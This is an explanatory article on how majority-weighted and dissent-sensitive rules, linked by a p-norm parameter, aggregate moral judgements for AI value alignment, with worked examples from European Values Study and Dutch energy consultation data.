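# Majority-weighted and dissent-sensitive aggregation of moral judgements: whose values a consensus represents

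## What is being combined, and what has to be chosen?

Aggregating moral judgements means combining what many people think right or wrong into one collective judgement. It is part of social choice theory, the study of how groups get from individual views to joint decisions. The theory dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785, and its modern form to Kenneth Arrow's of 1951. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject because they want machines to act on the values of populations, and populations disagree. Whose values the machines act on then depends largely on whether the collective judgement stays with the majority view or moves towards the people who disagree with it most.

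Suppose ten people judge an act on a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). Seven give it 0.6, two give it 0.4 and one gives it −1. The median, the middle value when the answers are put in order, is 0.6. The mean, or average, is 0.4. The midrange, the point halfway between the lowest and highest answers, is −0.2. So the same ten answers count as approval under the median and the mean, but as disapproval under the midrange.

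Each of these is an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual judgements into one. The result is the consensus, and a member's residual is the distance between their own judgement and the consensus. With the median, seven people have a residual of zero and the lone objector has one of 1.6. With the midrange, the objector and the seven each have a residual of 0.8, and the consensus is a number that nobody in the group gave. The midrange also does not depend on how many people hold a view. If ninety more people all answered 0.6, the mean would rise to 0.58 while the midrange would stay at −0.2.

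The median is a majority-weighted rule because its result follows the prevailing view, no matter how far away the other views are. The midrange is dissent-sensitive, since distant views shift it more than their numbers alone would. The mean falls between the two in its sensitivity to dissent. A single parameter, p, connects the three rules by setting how much weight large residuals get relative to small ones.

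### Judgements and value systems

A number between −1 and 1 captures little of a moral judgement. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) distinguish evaluative judgements, about which features of a situation matter and how much, from deontic judgements, which sort acts into permissible, obligatory and wrong. The scale captures the evaluative kind. The example counted every positive number as approval, which set a threshold of zero that nobody in the group had chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, the act would be rejected under the mean too.

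People also judge acts under several values at once. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), each person separately rates performing and not performing an action under each value. The same person then grades the values against one another from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. Someone might, for example, prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. The judgements and the importance given to each value make up a value system, and both can differ between people. In one of the paper's examples, Western mourners show respect at a funeral by wearing black, while Asian cultures may favour white.

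*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes two people who both put security first, though one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. Combining their priorities puts security at the top, but averaging their opposite judgements of gun ownership gives a result near zero, which is neither person's view. "Consensus" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the output, because it may be a view that nobody holds. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem with a method that sorts people into groups, each with its own agreement, and lets every member limit how far that agreement may differ from their own view. This is attractive where several answers can coexist, but a city deciding whether to build something still needs a single answer.

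### Why machines face the problem

Lera-Leri and colleagues take their problem from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. His 2020 account of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) starts by rejecting the hope that designers could avoid aggregation by writing the correct moral theory into a machine. Gabriel doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality, since each of the main Western theories either has implications that people find very hard to accept or leaves too much open. Even a designer who found the true theory would have no reliable way of convincing everyone else. People who reason carefully still end up with different moral beliefs, a fact that Gabriel takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Building a powerful machine on one doctrine would therefore impose that doctrine on everyone who reasonably rejects it.

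Gabriel therefore asks which principles people could accept as fair, rather than which moral theory is true. These could be principles that different traditions already endorse for their own reasons, such as human rights, or principles that people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. The remaining option is to combine individual views, which requires an aggregation rule.

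Gabriel has reservations about that route, because individual preferences are often inconsistent and maximising their total satisfaction does not account for who gets what. An older difficulty is that a whole population can be wrong, as past majorities were about practices that now count as serious injustices, and no rule for combining opinions corrects an error that nearly everyone shares. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current methods: crowdsourced moral judgements; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's choices between answers; and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. They argue that none of these gives a morally controversial output either enough evidence in its favour or enough political legitimacy. If they are right, a well-chosen aggregation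 rule is at most part of what would justify such an output.

### Who counts, how to ask them, how to combine the answers

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that a machine cannot simply adopt society's view, because society has no single view. A consensus depends on three choices that anyone building one has to make: who is in the group (standing), how to find out what each member thinks (measurement) and how to merge the results (aggregation).

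Who has standing can decide a case before any rule is applied. Without the objector in the group of ten, the median is 0.6, the mean 0.56 and the midrange 0.5, so all three rules approve. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants, who may like to go fast, while the people who live with the pollution have no say. One study that Baum cites found that programming alone changed such cars' energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Standing is harder to decide for other groups. About a quarter of living humans are under 15, future generations could vastly outnumber the present one, and many animals can suffer. If AI systems themselves had standing, someone could copy them until they outvoted everybody else. Baum's follow-up, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that people who want a different consensus might even change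 the society it comes from, through fertility policy or, at the extreme, genocide.

The method of measurement matters because people do not hold one consistent set of moral views. If an environmentalist drives fast, her car will learn to speed from her driving but to save energy from her answers to a questionnaire, and either record has some claim to be her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing, and much of this variation seems to come from how the rates were measured. Some theorists would rather measure what people would think after ideal reflection. Baum doubts that this always helps, citing the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that humanity should die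 out.

Choosing the answer format is also a moral decision. If the ten people can answer only yes or no, the result is nine to one, and the strength of the one person's objection is lost. The scale from −1 to 1 also loses information. Some people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything else, and a scale that stops at −1 treats their absolute prohibitions as merely large objections. Baum grants that such a cap may be needed to get any answer when two absolute prohibitions conflict, but it distorts the views of the people who hold them.

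Of these choices, social choice theorists have studied aggregation the longest. A classic problem is Condorcet's paradox. One person ranks three options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; a third ranks them C, A, B. The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, so majority voting yields no winner. Knowing how strong each preference is can break the cycle, provided that strengths can be compared between people.

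Weight, the influence each person has before judgements are combined, is part of the same choice. Baum warns with the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it and soon picked up obscenities from a vocal minority who kept coming back. The same can happen in the ten-person group. If the objector submits the same answer ten times and the others answer once each, the mean of the nineteen entries falls to −0.26 and the median to −1, while the midrange does not change. A majority-weighted rule protects the majority only if each person counts once. "One individual, one vote" would ensure that, but it also permits the "tyranny of the majority", as Baum notes. The United States gives every state two senators regardless of population to guard small states against it.

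Baum argues persuasively that designers cannot leave all these choices to the machine. A procedure can reconsider whose views count, but only through the people whose views it already counts, much as women in many countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum and Slavkovik similarly conclude that delegating moral questions to a collective process moves the moral choices elsewhere and often hides them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, makes the same point about the rules now in use, which include weighting groups by population, weighting them equally, picking views at random and letting each user choose. These rules encode different moral priorities, and according to the survey, developers should justify their choice by more than predictive performance. Aggregation still has some value because, as Baum concedes, it can reduce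 how far designers impose their own views.

### Three things that "listening to dissent" can mean

Someone who asks for a rule that respects dissent may want the consensus to move towards distant opinions. The midrange does that, whatever the reason for the distance. In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. Abia and colleagues discuss two kinds of outliers (people whose judgements lie far from most others') in this setting: people who need ramps instead of stairs, and a small faction whose only aim is to wreck the process. They recommend a dissent-sensitive rule for the people who need ramps and a majority-weighted one against the faction. An official can follow this sensible advice only after deciding which outliers should influence the result, and that can't be determined from the distances.

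Protecting the people who are worst off is a different aim. The usual rule for it is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst-off member fares best. Maximin compares how well people's lives go, which distance between opinions measures poorly. Suppose ten residents rate a ramp, and a wheelchair user gives it 1 while the other nine, who do not care, give it 0. The midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest ratings, is 0.5, which favours the ramp. If one of the nine resents the expense and answers −1 instead, the midrange falls to 0, because that objection offsets the wheelchair user's need to get into the building. Maximin would still favour the ramp, as long as being shut out is worse than paying a little more tax.

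Dissent can also come from a cohesive minority, a group smaller than half whose members share the same objections. If the first example is changed so that six people answer 0.6, three answer −0.4 and one answers −1, opposition grows from one person to four. The median is still 0.6 and the midrange is still −0.2, while the mean falls from 0.4 to 0.14. So even a rule that is as dissent-sensitive as possible can give a sizeable minority no weight if someone else's answer is more extreme.

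Abia and colleagues treat these aims as one. In a single argument for one rule, they describe ramp users as outliers, as a minority and as disadvantaged. All three descriptions fit ramp users, but often they will not fit the same people. A person with extreme opinions may be rich and comfortable, and a badly treated group may have learned to give moderate answers.

### The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian"

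The same blurring affects the standard names for the rules. González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, derived three ethical principles as special cases of minimising one measure of distance. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) links p = 1, which gives the median, to Bentham's utilitarianism, and p = infinity, which gives the midrange, to Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Lera-Leri and colleagues call these two settings "utilitarian" and "egalitarian", as do Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues (2026). Abia and colleagues prefer "Rawlsian" to "egalitarian".

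Both names assume that people fare worse the further the consensus lies from their opinion. Even then, "utilitarian" fits the median only if each extra step of distance harms everyone equally. If the harm grows with the square of the distance, the total is lowest at the mean. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues themselves give their simulated agents squared losses, scaled by how much each agent cares about the value concerned. "Egalitarian" is also open to question, because Abia and colleagues associate equality with p = 1, where everyone has equal impact, and fairness with the opposite end. Whether either label describes what the rules do is partly an empirical question, and later findings bear on it, first from European survey answers and then from the compromises that people judge fair.

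## How does one parameter move a consensus from the majority towards distant views?

The median, the mean and the midrange all solve the same problem, which is to find the number closest to a whole group's judgements. They give different answers because there is more than one way to add up how far a number lies from many people. Let xᵢ be the judgement of member i, wᵢ that member's weight and x a candidate for the consensus. The distance from x to the group is then

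Uₚ(x) = [ w₁|x₁ − x|ᵖ + w₂|x₂ − x|ᵖ + … + wₙ|xₙ − x|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

and the consensus is the x with the smallest Uₚ. To compute the distance, raise each residual |xᵢ − x| to the power p, multiply it by the member's weight, add everything up and take the p-th root. The root makes no difference to which x comes out lowest. It does bring the total back to the scale of the judgements, and it lets Uₚ settle at the largest single residual as p grows towards infinity. For a value system with many entries, the sum also runs over the entries.

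The formula came to this subject from operational research. Earlier authors had combined the rankings of several committees by minimising their total disagreement with the result. *Distance-based consensus methods* (González-Pachón and Romero, 1999) added a model that minimises the largest disagreement, and another that contains both as special cases. *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011), by the same pair, treats the two ends as a majority principle and a minority principle and uses p to find compromises between them. González-Pachón and Romero later derived a principle named after Marx, alongside Bentham's and Rawls's, which requires everyone's residual to be equal. This requirement often has no solution. In the group of ten, for instance, no number is equally far from 0.6, 0.4 and −1.

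In 2022 Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the formula to value systems, once for the judgements of actions and once for the importance of each value, so p can differ between the two. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024), Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues extended it to data with any number of dimensions and tried it on a Dutch energy consultation as well as on European survey answers.

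### Why the three averages come out of it

Suppose that p = 1, the weights are equal, and six people lie to the right of x and four to the left. Moving x to the right by 0.01 shortens six residuals by 0.01 and lengthens four by the same amount, so the total falls by 0.02. The total keeps falling until x reaches the median, where neither side outnumbers the other. How far away the people on each side are makes no difference. If the number of people is even, every point between the two middle answers gives the same minimum total.

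For p = 2, the total is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when the weighted differences wᵢ(xᵢ − x) add up to zero. Solving for x gives the weighted mean, the sum of all wᵢxᵢ divided by the sum of all wᵢ. For p = infinity, only the largest residual counts. Moving x towards the most distant member reduces that residual until the member at the opposite end is equally far away, which puts x at the midrange.

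The same slope condition covers every p above 1. At the consensus, the members on the left and those on the right pull equally hard, and each member pulls with a force of

wᵢ|xᵢ − x|ᵖ⁻¹.

At p = 1 the exponent is zero, so people with the same weight pull equally hard from any distance. At p = 2 someone twice as far away pulls twice as hard, at p = 3 four times as hard, and at p = 5 sixteen times as hard. As p approaches infinity, the most distant members outpull everyone else combined.

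In the group of ten, where seven people answered 0.6, two answered 0.4 and one answered −1, the consensus at p = 3 is 0.17. The objector is 1.17 away and pulls with a force of 1.38. Each of the seven is 0.43 away and pulls with a force of only 0.18, so it takes all seven and a small pull from the other two to balance the objector. As p rises, the consensus crosses zero just below p = 5, where the group's approval turns into disapproval although nobody has changed their answer, and it reaches −0.11 at p = 10. Because pull grows with distance for any p above 1, members can pull harder by exaggerating.

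### Two camps

The effect of p is easiest to see when a share q of the group answers 0 and everyone else answers 1. The forces balance when q·xᵖ⁻¹ = (1 − q)(1 − x)ᵖ⁻¹, which rearranges to

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − q)/q)^(1/(p − 1)).

With 10% of the group at 0, the fraction (1 − q)/q is 9. At p = 2 the consensus is 0.9, the ordinary mean. At p = 3 the odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the consensus is 0.75. The table also shows results for a larger and a smaller minority.

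| Share answering 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 10 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

At p = 1 a minority has no influence until it reaches half the group, and then the result flips. Higher values of p give every minority some influence, but small minorities gain the most in proportion to their size. At p = 3, the 10% minority moves the consensus to 0.75, as far as 25% of the group would move an ordinary average. The 1% minority gets the influence of 9%, while the 40% minority gets that of only 45%. Raising p beyond 2 therefore does little for a large cohesive minority but greatly increases the influence of a few people with distant views.

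### What happens to weights

Weights lose their effect as p grows. Doubling the weight of everyone at 1 doubles the fraction (1 − q)/q, which multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by 2^(1/(p − 1)). That factor is 2 at p = 2, 1.41 at p = 3 and 1.08 at p = 10, and it approaches 1 as p goes to infinity. Adding people to a camp has the same effect as adding weight, so extra supporters do not move the midrange. When Lera-Leri and colleagues weighted European countries by population and then equally, the two results differed at p = 1 and were identical at infinity. At infinity, a country with any weight above zero has as much influence as the largest if it holds the most extreme view.

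Whether the weights still matter as p goes to infinity depends on where they enter the formula. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2023) raises the weight to the power p together with the residual. In the limit, its consensus minimises the largest wᵢ|xᵢ − x|, so the weights still affect the result. Suppose that a country with weight 1 answers 0 and a country with weight 9 answers 1. The limit is 0.5 under the formula above and 0.9 under the paper's. But if the large country split into nine countries of weight 1, the paper's limit would also fall to 0.5, even though nobody's views had changed. Neither formula counts people at the limit, so an official who wants population to matter there would need a different rule.

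### The transition point

Since p has no natural midpoint, it is hard to tell whether a value such as p = 3 is moderate. To test this, Lera-Leri and colleagues compute the consensus at p = 1 and at infinity, then look for the p whose consensus is equally far from both. They call this p the transition point. Values below it form the "utilitarian zone" and values above it the "egalitarian zone".

For the two camps, the transition point is the p at which the consensus reaches 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5. This is p = 3 when 10% of the group is at 0, about 5.2 when 1% is, and about 1.4 when 40% is. So p = 3 counts as utilitarian in a group with a tiny minority and as egalitarian in one with a large minority. A symmetric group has no transition point, because every p gives the centre.

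The transition point also varies in real data. Lera-Leri and colleagues found it near 3 for the Dutch consultation and between 2 and 3 for the European survey. It can even differ within one value system. In the 2022 analysis with population weights, p = 2.5 fell in the egalitarian zone for judgements of actions and slightly inside the utilitarian zone for the importance of values. Both papers recommend plotting these distances before choosing p. The plot shows an official what a given p will do, but the official could also use it to pick the p that produces the result they already wanted. Fixing p beforehand prevents this, but the official then does not know how much dissent will count.

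The papers also look for a limit point, a value of p beyond which the consensus is practically the same as at infinity. In the 2024 paper it is 13 or 15 for the Dutch data, depending on which part of the value system is being combined, and 6 or 7 for the European data. Salas-Molina and colleagues saw little difference from p = 3 upwards in a Swedish data set, but they warn that other data may behave differently. The 2024 limit points are probably too low, because they mark where Uₚ stops falling noticeably from one p to the next, and the consensus can still be moving then. When the Dutch residents' rankings of five values were combined, the top value was at position 2.00 for p = 1, 2.74 for p = 10 and 3.00 for infinity. In the two-camp case with a 10% minority, the consensus does not come within 0.01 of its limit until p is about 56.

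### Finding the consensus in practice

At p = 1 and p = infinity, the problem can be solved by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints. For p = infinity, this means finding the smallest number D such that no residual exceeds D. At p = 2, the solution is simply the weighted mean.

For other values of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares, which turns the problem into a series of weighted means. Because |r|ᵖ equals |r|ᵖ⁻² times r², a residual raised to the power p can be treated as a squared residual with weight |r|ᵖ⁻². The algorithm starts from a guess, calculates these weights, takes the weighted mean, and repeats with the new residuals.

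This simple version can fail. With two camps, a 10% minority and p = 3, an algorithm that starts from the mean of 0.9 moves to 0.5, then back to 0.9, and never reaches the correct answer of 0.75. According to *Fast Algorithms for $\ell_p$-Regression* (2022), the basic version is certain to converge only for p between 1.5 and 3, and it already diverges at about 3.5. *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression* (Adil, Peng and Sachdeva, 2019) gave the first version with a proof of fast convergence for every finite p from 2 upwards. Lera-Leri and colleagues use that version and describe it as certain to converge for any p, but the proof does not cover values between 1 and 2. This gap matters little here as long as no constraint links the items, because each item can then be solved separately, and Uₚ falls to its minimum and then rises, so a simple search will find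 it.

### Loose ends at infinity, and using several values of p

Infinity itself is an exception, because the formula then minimises the largest residual across all items together. This fixes the consensus value only for the item on which people differ most. The other items can take any value that does not create a larger residual.

This has affected published results. For p = infinity, the 2022 paper reports a consensus of 0.234 on how non-religious people judge divorce in the European data, and the 2024 paper reports 0.159. Both values satisfy the formula. Going by the national figures in the 2022 paper, so would any value from about −0.02 to 0.33, because countries differ more over whether gay couples make good parents. Taking the midrange of each item separately would give a single value of about 0.16 for divorce.

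The formula for p = infinity leaves some items undetermined, which can exaggerate how much dissent-sensitivity raises the average residual. In a Swedish example, seven people who use a forest in Lycksele for recreation compared five planning criteria in pairs. Salas-Molina and colleagues found that going from p = 1 to infinity lowered the largest residual from 6 to 4 but raised the average from 1.05 to 3.03. When they minimised the distances for p = 2 and infinity together, the largest residual was still 4 but the average was only 1.21, so most of the earlier increase came from the undetermined items.

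Salas-Molina and colleagues developed this method of combining several values of p for groups whose members disagree about p itself. It minimises a sum of the distances Uₚ, weighted by a share for each p. Adding the raw distances does not work because they differ in size. In the Swedish case the distance was about 184 at p = 1 and 4 at infinity, so giving both equal shares returned exactly the p = 1 consensus. Dividing each distance by the lowest value it can reach on its own solves this problem. Combining p = 1 and infinity in this way kept the largest residual at 4, with an average of 1.13, only 7% above the minimum. They also argue that the shares are easier to interpret than p, which has a clear meaning only at 1, 2 and infinity. That is a good reason to prefer the combined method, though someone still has to set the shares.

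### When separate answers do not fit together

Solving each item separately is convenient, but it may produce a consensus that no one could hold. In the Dutch consultation, researchers recorded for each of 795 residents whether each of five values was relevant to each of six energy policies (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lera-Leri and colleagues report that the consensus at p = 1 was 0 for every value-policy pair, even though 45% of residents linked one of the policies to leadership. At p = ∞ it was 0.5 for every pair, an answer no resident could have given.

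The consensus can also break a rule that every member followed. Suppose three residents each have 100 points to divide among three projects, and each gives all 100 to a different one. The median for each project is 0, so nothing gets funded. The midrange for each is 50, which allocates 150 points in total. Of the three methods, only the mean keeps the total at 100. Salas-Molina and colleagues can prevent this by adding constraints to the minimisation, such as a fixed total, but then the consensus can no longer be computed one item at a time.

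Logical connections are harder to preserve. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is justified if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The last three rows show the consensus for different values of p.

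| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p = 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| p = infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Although each worker is consistent, at p = 1 the group accepts all three reasons for the sacrifice and unanimously rejects the sacrifice. Raising p does not solve the problem. If anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, p = 2 leads to the same contradiction, and at p = ∞ the group has no view on any of the reasons.

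If the workers let their collective answers on the three reasons decide, they would give up a pay rise that all of them want to keep. Voting only on the sacrifice itself would leave the group without consistent reasons for its decision. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that meets a few modest conditions, modelled on majority voting, can turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgements into a consistent collective set. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes their theorem as the first of many such results.

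Their theorem concerns yes-or-no judgements, but graded value systems have a similar problem. Suppose one person cares only about security and judges an act at −0.2 under security and 1 under freedom. Another cares only about freedom and judges the same act at −0.2 under freedom and 1 under security. If an overall verdict is the sum of the judgements, each multiplied by the importance of its value, both people reject the act at −0.2. For every p above 1, combining importance and judgements separately gives each value an importance of 0.5 and the act a score of 0.4 under each value. The resulting value system therefore approves the act at 0.4, although both people reject it. Combining the two overall verdicts directly would avoid this, but would not produce a shared value system that a machine could apply to new cases.

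*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting on yes-or-no judgements stays consistent if people can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. The three workers cannot be lined up like this, because on each of the three reasons a different worker disagrees with the other two. All three would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends.

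## What did the choice change when it was applied to European survey data?

Changing p reversed the order of two values in the European survey that Lera-Leri and colleagues used. In their Dutch energy consultation data, both extremes of p produced a consensus that could not have helped officials choose a policy. Much of this difference arises because each member in the European data is a country average, while each member in the Dutch data is an individual person.

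### Religion, divorce and same-sex parents in 34 countries

In their 2022 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues used three questions from the European Values Study, a large survey programme on what people in Europe believe and value. One asks respondents how important religion is in their life. They took the share of people in a country who call it important as that country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness". Georgia has the highest figure, 0.94, and Czechia the lowest, 0.22.

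The other two questions ask whether divorce can be justified and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The researchers put the answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and averaged them separately for religious and non-religious people in each country. The religious average became the country's judgement under religiosity, and the non-religious average became its judgement under permissiveness.

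These measures are rough, because people can find religion unimportant without being permissive. Non-religious Armenians, for example, rate divorce at −0.45, lower than religious people do in every country except Armenia and Georgia. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate the method, not to describe European values. The numbers are still useful for seeing how p and the weights affect the consensus when people really disagree. The table gives the consensus preference for religiosity, where a value above 0.5 means religiosity comes first.

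| Weights | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| Equal for every country | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |

With population weights, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity comes first from p = 3. Germany, France and Great Britain have large populations and figures below 0.4, so they keep the consensus low when p is small. As p rises, Georgia's distance matters more relative to their size. The consensus moves only from 0.495 to 0.521 when the order reverses. Two officials who picked p = 2 and p = 3, neither of them extreme, would therefore report opposite priorities for the same continent.

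With equal weights, both papers report that religiosity leads at every p. At p = 1, this result is arbitrary. The figure is 0.48 or lower in 17 of the 34 countries and 0.51 or higher in the other 17, so every number from 0.48 to 0.51 gives the same minimum total distance. The software returned 0.504, but the usual convention of taking the point halfway between the two middle countries would give 0.495 and put permissiveness first.

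At infinity, both rows end at 0.580, the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. The other 32 countries could have given any answers between those two without changing it. Georgia and Czechia together have about 2% of the roughly 687 million people in the data. Without Georgia, the highest figure would have been Montenegro's 0.87, and the consensus would have fallen to 0.545. Religiosity would still have ranked first, because with Czechia at 0.22 that requires only one country above 0.78, and the data include seven.

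### Which way the distant views pull

The choice also changed the verdict on same-sex parents. With population weights, the consensus among religious people falls from 0.007 at p = 1 to −0.128 at p = 2. Among non-religious people, it starts at 0.187, drops to 0.015 at p = 3 and ends at −0.077. The ratings of divorce also fall but stay above zero.

A dissent-sensitive rule does not necessarily favour conservative views. With equal weights, the consensus among religious people on same-sex parents rises with p, from −0.288 at p = 1 to −0.148 at infinity. Most of the 34 countries disapprove, so the view furthest from the median is Iceland's, at 0.54. The weights determine where the majority is and therefore who counts as a dissenter. With population weights, the median rises to about zero, and the furthest view is Azerbaijan's, at −0.83.

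For this judgement, the weights made more difference than p. At p = 1, switching from equal to population weights raises the consensus by 0.295, whereas increasing p from 1 to infinity with population weights lowers it by 0.155. For divorce among non-religious people, p made more difference, 0.344 compared with 0.185 for the weights. An official who chooses p carefully but takes the weights for granted may therefore overlook the more important choice.

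### Why the two papers disagree at infinity

The 2022 and 2024 papers use the same country data but report different results at infinity for three of the four judgements, because at infinity the formula determines a single value only for the judgement with the widest spread. That is non-religious people's judgement of same-sex parents, which ranges from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. Its best value, −0.075, is 0.775 from both countries, and the other judgements can take any value within that distance of every country.

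The table compares the published results with the ranges that this condition allows, calculated from the country figures.

| Judgement | Lowest and highest country | Midpoint | Allowed range | 2022 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex parents, religious people | Azerbaijan −0.83, Iceland 0.54 | −0.15 | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.158 | −0.148 |
| Same-sex parents, non-religious people | Azerbaijan −0.85, Iceland 0.70 | −0.08 | −0.08 only | −0.077 | −0.077 |
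| Divorce, religious people | Georgia −0.50, Sweden 0.56 | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.28 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Divorce, non-religious people | Armenia −0.45, Sweden 0.76 | 0.16 | −0.02 to 0.33 | 0.234 | 0.159 |

All the published values fall within the ranges the formula allows, and the papers agree on the one item whose value it determines. The 2024 results are the better choice because they are also very close to the midpoints, which the consensus approaches as p tends to infinity. The range for divorce among religious people includes zero, so the formula does not determine whether the consensus approves of divorce. Both papers report slight approval, but −0.2 would satisfy the formula equally well.

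### An energy consultation with an empty result

In the spring of 2020, after earlier sustainable energy projects had met public resistance, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents what should guide its energy policy. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Four annotators marked the values in the 3,229 explanations, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

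Each resident's value system consisted of a ranking of the five values and a grid of 30 cells showing which values mattered for which option, both estimated from the resident's points and explanations. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 795 of these value systems with equal weights.

Every cell in the consensus grid is 0 at p = 1, because no cell applied to half of the residents, and 0.5 at p = ∞. The cell closest to a majority was leadership as a reason for the municipality to take charge, which applied to 45.2% of residents. Self-determination as a reason for residents to generate their own energy applied to 39.6%, and nature and landscape as a reason to concentrate large-scale generation in a few places applied to 34.9%.

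The rankings of the values behave differently. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness ties with nature and landscape for first place, and the other three values tie behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness is first and nature and landscape is second. At p = ∞, all five values tie at position 3, the centre of the ranking. Among 795 people, somebody will almost always rank a given value first and somebody else will rank it last, so a tie at infinity reveals very little about the residents.

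Neither extreme value of p would have helped the municipality choose. If an official scored each option by the values that support it, all six would get zero at p = 1 and the same positive score at p = infinity. Yet residents gave an average of 29 points to the municipality taking the lead, 22 to residents doing it themselves and fewer than 5 to becoming a major energy supplier. At p = 2, adding up the five cells for each option gives 0.79, 0.78 and 0.20 for these three. The resulting order of all six options almost matches the order by points, but partly because residents explained only the options to which they had given points.

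That feature of the data also casts doubt on what the zeros mean. The cell averages in the 2024 paper closely follow Liscio and colleagues' counts of how often annotators found each value in the explanations. A zero therefore seems to mean that a resident did not mention a value, not that they judged it irrelevant. Someone who gave an option no points, and so wrote nothing about it, has zeros for all five values. The majority that produces the empty grid at p = 1 may consist largely of people who expressed no view.

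The explanations were much less evenly divided. Leadership made up 58% of the mentions of the five values in explanations for having the municipality take charge, and nature and landscape made up 69% in explanations for concentrating generation in a few places. If the researchers had counted only the residents who explained a given option, the consensus at p = 1 might not have been empty. Counting silence as a "no" when measuring support may have mattered more here than the choice of p.

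### What the smaller maximum cost

Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend comparing residuals before choosing p, so that an official can see what the majority gives up to bring the consensus closer to the minority. In the Dutch rankings, going from p = 1 to infinity cut the largest residual from 3 positions to 2 and raised the average by up to 8%. In the grid of values and options, the largest residual fell from 1 to 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues report that the average in the grid rose sevenfold, but the cell averages in their paper give an increase from 0.093 to 0.5, or about 5.4 times.

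For the rankings, the smaller maximum residual came with a five-way tie, which the residuals do not show. A tie puts every value in the middle of the ranking, so it is never very far from anybody's view, but it gives no guidance. An official who compared only the residuals would see a favourable trade-off and miss its main drawback.

The same comparison favours a high p more in the European data. For the preference between religiosity and permissiveness with equal weights, the country figures give a largest residual of 0.44 at p = 1 and 0.36 at infinity, while the average residual rises only from 0.181 to 0.186. The result at infinity still ranks one value above the other.

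### Countries or people?

The European result at infinity is more informative than the Dutch one because the researchers had already averaged the answers within each country, and averages are closer together than individual answers. In a survey of this size, some people will say that divorce is never justified and others that it always is, so the midrange of individual answers would be zero, just as the Dutch midrange was 0.5 in every cell.

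The reversal between the two values also depends on this first step. Since each country's figure is a share of its people, the population-weighted mean of 0.495 is roughly the share of all people in the 34 countries who call religion important. If each person is instead counted separately, as 1 if they call religion important and 0 if they don't, the zeros are a 50.5% majority and the consensus at p = 1 is 0. The consensus rises to 0.495 at p = 2 and 0.498 at p = 3, and reaches 0.5 only at infinity. Religiosity does not take the lead at any value of p.

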